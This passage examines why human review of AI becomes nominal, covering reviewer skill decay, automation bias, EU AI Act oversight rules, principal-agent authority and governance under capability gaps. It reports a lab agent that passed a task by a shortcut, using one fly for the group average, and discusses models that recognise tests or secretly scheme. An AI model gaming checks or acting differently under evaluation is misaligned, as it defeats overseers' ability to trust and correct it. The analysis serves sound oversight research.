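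*The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss. Reviewers learn when they work through an AI failure, and their skill fades when they let the AI decide. Suppose working through one failure restores the skill lost over ten cases left to the AI. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, the reviewer has to engage fully with half of all cases to stay competent. If it fails in 1%, the reviewer has to engage with 91%, so the AI saves little time. Checking correct work may also teach something, but the paper shows that the problem remains unless it teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

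The same paper cites a 2023 study of people reading medical scans. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The readers looked at the scan in both cases, so requiring a person to look at the evidence does not ensure an independent judgement.

### Overseeing agents in a laboratory

Agents add another difficulty because a reviewer may need to know how an agent reached its result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

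In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

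Another task involved deciding when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so the lead researcher worried that an agent moving data between them carelessly could attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program would still run and the graph would still look plausible.

These researchers had unusually good conditions for review. They had designed the tasks, knew the science, and were there to evaluate the agents, whereas an ordinary user wants to get on with the work. The record of an agent's steps can also be very long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart.

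The lead researcher did have one quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their traces on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the check would miss a shift of one frame, and only somebody who knew how flies walk would have thought to use it.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They criticise developers for supplying pause buttons and approval prompts without meeting these conditions, because a pause button is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The user may still take the blame when something goes wrong.

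### What the law can require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. It requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

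The duty does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for others to 2028.

Article 14 addresses several of the problems Passi and Singh found, and it at least gives an overseer grounds to demand better tools. But reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and the article sets no minimum catch rate. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and document everything, while they rejected no more bad decisions than good ones. The World Economic Forum commentary makes a similar point about the EU's data protection law. Regulators say that a token human review does not satisfy the law's limits on automated decisions, and that the reviewer must have both the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data.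 A law can give reviewers that authority, but they may lose the knowledge if they don't use it.

Regulators could ask companies to report how well their reviewers catch planted errors, along with their review procedures. This would be hard to do fairly, since a company that chose its own errors could choose easy ones.

### Formal and real authority

Reviewers may also have good reasons to approve work they have not checked. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal can overrule a subordinate's proposed project, but a principal who knows nothing about the projects does better to approve the proposal than to pick an alternative blindly. The subordinate then has real authority, though the principal keeps formal authority.

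Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal. Let E be the chance that the principal learns enough to find it, and e the chance that the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal. The subordinate's favourite project is worth only αB to the principal on average, where α measures how well their interests match. The principal can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of learning

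Suppose B is $100 and α is 0.9. If the subordinate finds a project half the time, an uninformed principal gets $45 on average and an informed one gets $100, so information is worth $55. If the subordinate always finds a project, the uninformed principal gets $90 on average and information is worth only $10. A principal who has to spend $30 to become informed would investigate in the first case and rubber-stamp in the second. The subordinate is equally loyal in both cases, so greater capability alone makes it sensible for the principal to stop checking.

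One of the main purposes of reviewing an AI is to find out α. If the principal believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, each project approved without investigation brings in $20 on average instead of the expected $90. A principal who no longer investigates may never discover the mistake. The model also assumes that following the subordinate is better than doing nothing. If an AI's preferred plan might be disastrous, an uninformed reviewer may do better to reject everything.

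Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency also transfer real authority to subordinates. Company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, for example, usually have to approve it. AI is likely to increase both pressures, because it can produce work faster than anyone can read it. One benefit of giving up control in the model is that subordinates put more effort into finding projects when they expect to get their way. This may be a poor reason to give up control over an AI, which doesn't need that expectation to work hard.

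*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI that advises managers. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on everything. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a practical test of whether a person's approval is more than ceremonial. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation or refer it to somebody else. These conditions are necessary, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still not understand the answers.

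### Whether separate checks fail together

Legislatures that oversee central banks also know less than the people they oversee, and the arrangement mostly works. With help from staff economists, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders about their decisions, and eventually replace those leaders. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this depends on the assumption that overseers think in broadly the same way as the people they oversee, and can therefore evaluate their work independently. Rost calls this assumption cognitive comparability, and argues that political theorists have rarely stated it because it has always held.

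A central bank has to disclose its reasoning, answer questions and face consequences for poor performance. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses. A bank that explains itself badly may still face tough questions from a committee, and its leaders may still lose their jobs.

Rost expects this to change if the party being overseen is far more capable than its overseers. Legislators who could not evaluate its work would be unable to follow its disclosures, judge its answers or tell when it deserved a penalty. The checks would then fail together, just as two channels of information are little better than one if they miss the same actions.

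Rost reached this conclusion by imagining a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government and assessing it against six criteria from political theory and AI safety. The criteria include whether citizens can understand the reasons for its decisions, contest those decisions, and shut the system down. The arrangement failed at least four of the six. Rost acknowledges the obvious objection that a system defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail a test that requires understandable reasons. Rost replies that the criteria are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. The criteria evidently can distinguish between human institutions, but the verdict on the imagined AI still follows largely from how Rost defined it.

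The claim that checks fail together is easier to test, and it seems too broad. Many checks take much less understanding than doing the work. Anyone can see that prices have doubled without knowing how a central bank sets interest rates. A weak computer can use Freivalds's method to check a matrix product it couldn't have calculated in the same time. Reviewers can see from a log that an agent contacted a forbidden server, even if nobody knows why it did.

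Rost's second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), accepts part of this. A regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how the system works. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who run the plant. Rost adds that nobody can count an AI's capabilities like this, since tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

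The power to stop a system is also only as useful as the regulator's judgment about when to use it. A regulator that cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones will stop both equally often, so its review becomes a formality again. Checks that require little understanding can help with that judgment, but only when the harm has observable effects. Rost's argument therefore applies best to work whose faults stay hidden until it is too late, such as a flawed long-term strategy.

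### Six present-day arrangements

The second paper rates existing arrangements on the same six criteria, as strong, adequate, strained or failing. They include the use of statistical tools in American courts to predict reoffending, and the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table shows three of the ratings for each arrangement and the number of problems across all six. Rost orders the cases by how far the AI's capability exceeds its overseers', except for the IAEA, which is included because people often propose it as a model for AI.

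| Arrangement | Public justification | Accountability | Power to correct or stop | Criteria strained or failing, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools | Strained | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| FDA and medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| IAEA inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | 2 |
| UK AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | 4 |
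| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | 6 |

Rost sees a change in what keeps overseers ignorant, from a company's secrecy to the system's own behaviour. COMPAS, a well-known sentencing tool, predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do, and the only thing that stops outsiders from examining it is that its maker treats it as a trade secret. A law requiring disclosure could solve that, but disclosure helps much less with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Rost predicts that disclosure should still let overseers govern a very capable system that doesn't adapt to them, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

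The ratings are weak evidence that a capability gap causes the problems. Rost alone made them, and says another analyst could reasonably disagree about the borderline ones. The weakest institutions in the sample also oversee the most capable systems. Companies chose to make their commitments voluntary, and the UK institute cannot block a model's release because Parliament has not given it that power. Without the voluntary commitments and the IAEA, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show little trend. Rost notes that ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit about as well, because the FDA has been regulating since 1906.

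Later events give the institutional explanation some support. Rost describes companies' reports on themselves as the only way to hold them to their voluntary commitments. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were letting in outside assessors. This improved accountability somewhat, even though their models had become more capable by then. The improvement doesn't show that better institutions could keep up with more capable models indefinitely.

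### Four alternatives to nominal review

A company that finds its review has become a formality can try to fix it with better incentives and tools. If the reviewers cannot evaluate the work, the company has roughly four options.

One option is to delegate to the AI only tasks whose results people can check. Rost recommends something like this for any AI with a role in government. This restriction keeps approval meaningful, but gives up whatever the AI could have contributed to research strategy, policy and other work that has no reliable test. People may also wrongly think they can check a task's results, as the fruit fly case shows.

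The boundary is also hard to maintain. Rost expects that legislators would be tempted to hand over one more subject after each success, and several at once in a crisis. As a partial remedy, the FDA lets makers of AI devices agree in advance which changes they may make after approval, and any other change triggers a new review. A company could fix the limits of an AI's role in the same way, although Rost warns that a system able to game its overseers might exploit the limits too.

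Refusing any work the reviewer doesn't understand is safer but can be very expensive. Suppose each good piece of work is worth $1,000, each bad one costs $50,000, and 1% are bad. Approving everything unread earns an average of $490 per piece, and refusing everything forgoes that money. If a bad piece costs $200,000 instead, approving everything loses an average of $1,010 per piece, and refusal is the better choice. But the calculation depends on the 1% figure, which a company with nominal review has little basis for estimating.

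The company could instead require the AI to explain itself in terms people can follow. Rost points out that if an AI's advantage comes from reasoning that people cannot perform, it would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in human terms. The loss may be small in mathematics, since people have often been able to follow AI proofs that they could not find. It could be much larger in subjects where the best answer has no short explanation.

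Keeping decisions reversible lets a company act on work it has not fully understood. It might run an AI's new payment system beside the old one for three months, and switch back if customers lose money. This delays the change, and the company has to maintain both systems and keep people who know how to run the old one. The last requirement is easy to underestimate, because staff lose their skills while the AI does the work. If nobody can run the old system, the company cannot switch back to it.

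Reversing harm also depends on somebody noticing it in time, and on the overseen party giving up its power when asked. The Roman Republic gave dictators sweeping authority in emergencies, but for no more than six months. Rost notes that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but that emergency powers have more often expanded. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as publishing a dangerous method or breaking into somebody else's computer.

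Finally, the company can defer openly to the AI. Nominal review is no safer than having no reviewers, and it uses up the reviewers' time and leads everyone else to believe that somebody has checked. Open deference at least lets customers and regulators object. It may even give better results on some tasks. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. The experimenters could score the answers, though, so the result is weaker evidence about work that nobody can score.

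Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, expects this to become hard to avoid because companies that insist on human decisions will fall behind. It thinks people in a great hurry would probably do best to defer to AI only slightly more capable than the task requires, since more capable systems are harder to align and control. It also says deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better.

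Redwood Research hopes that AI which starts out trustworthy and wise enough would make its successors more so. Given such a start, it estimates a chance of perhaps more than 90% that the AI would manage the risks, even with only a month or so of lead over outside dangers. But Redwood mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out AI that is secretly scheming against them, and that the AI does not behave differently because it recognises a test. Evidence from current models gives little reason to assume either.

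Companies can defer to an AI on some tasks while people keep control of the rest. Redwood Research expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does. It limits the harm from misplaced trust to the deferred tasks, as long as the people who kept control can still recognise a failure and take the work back.
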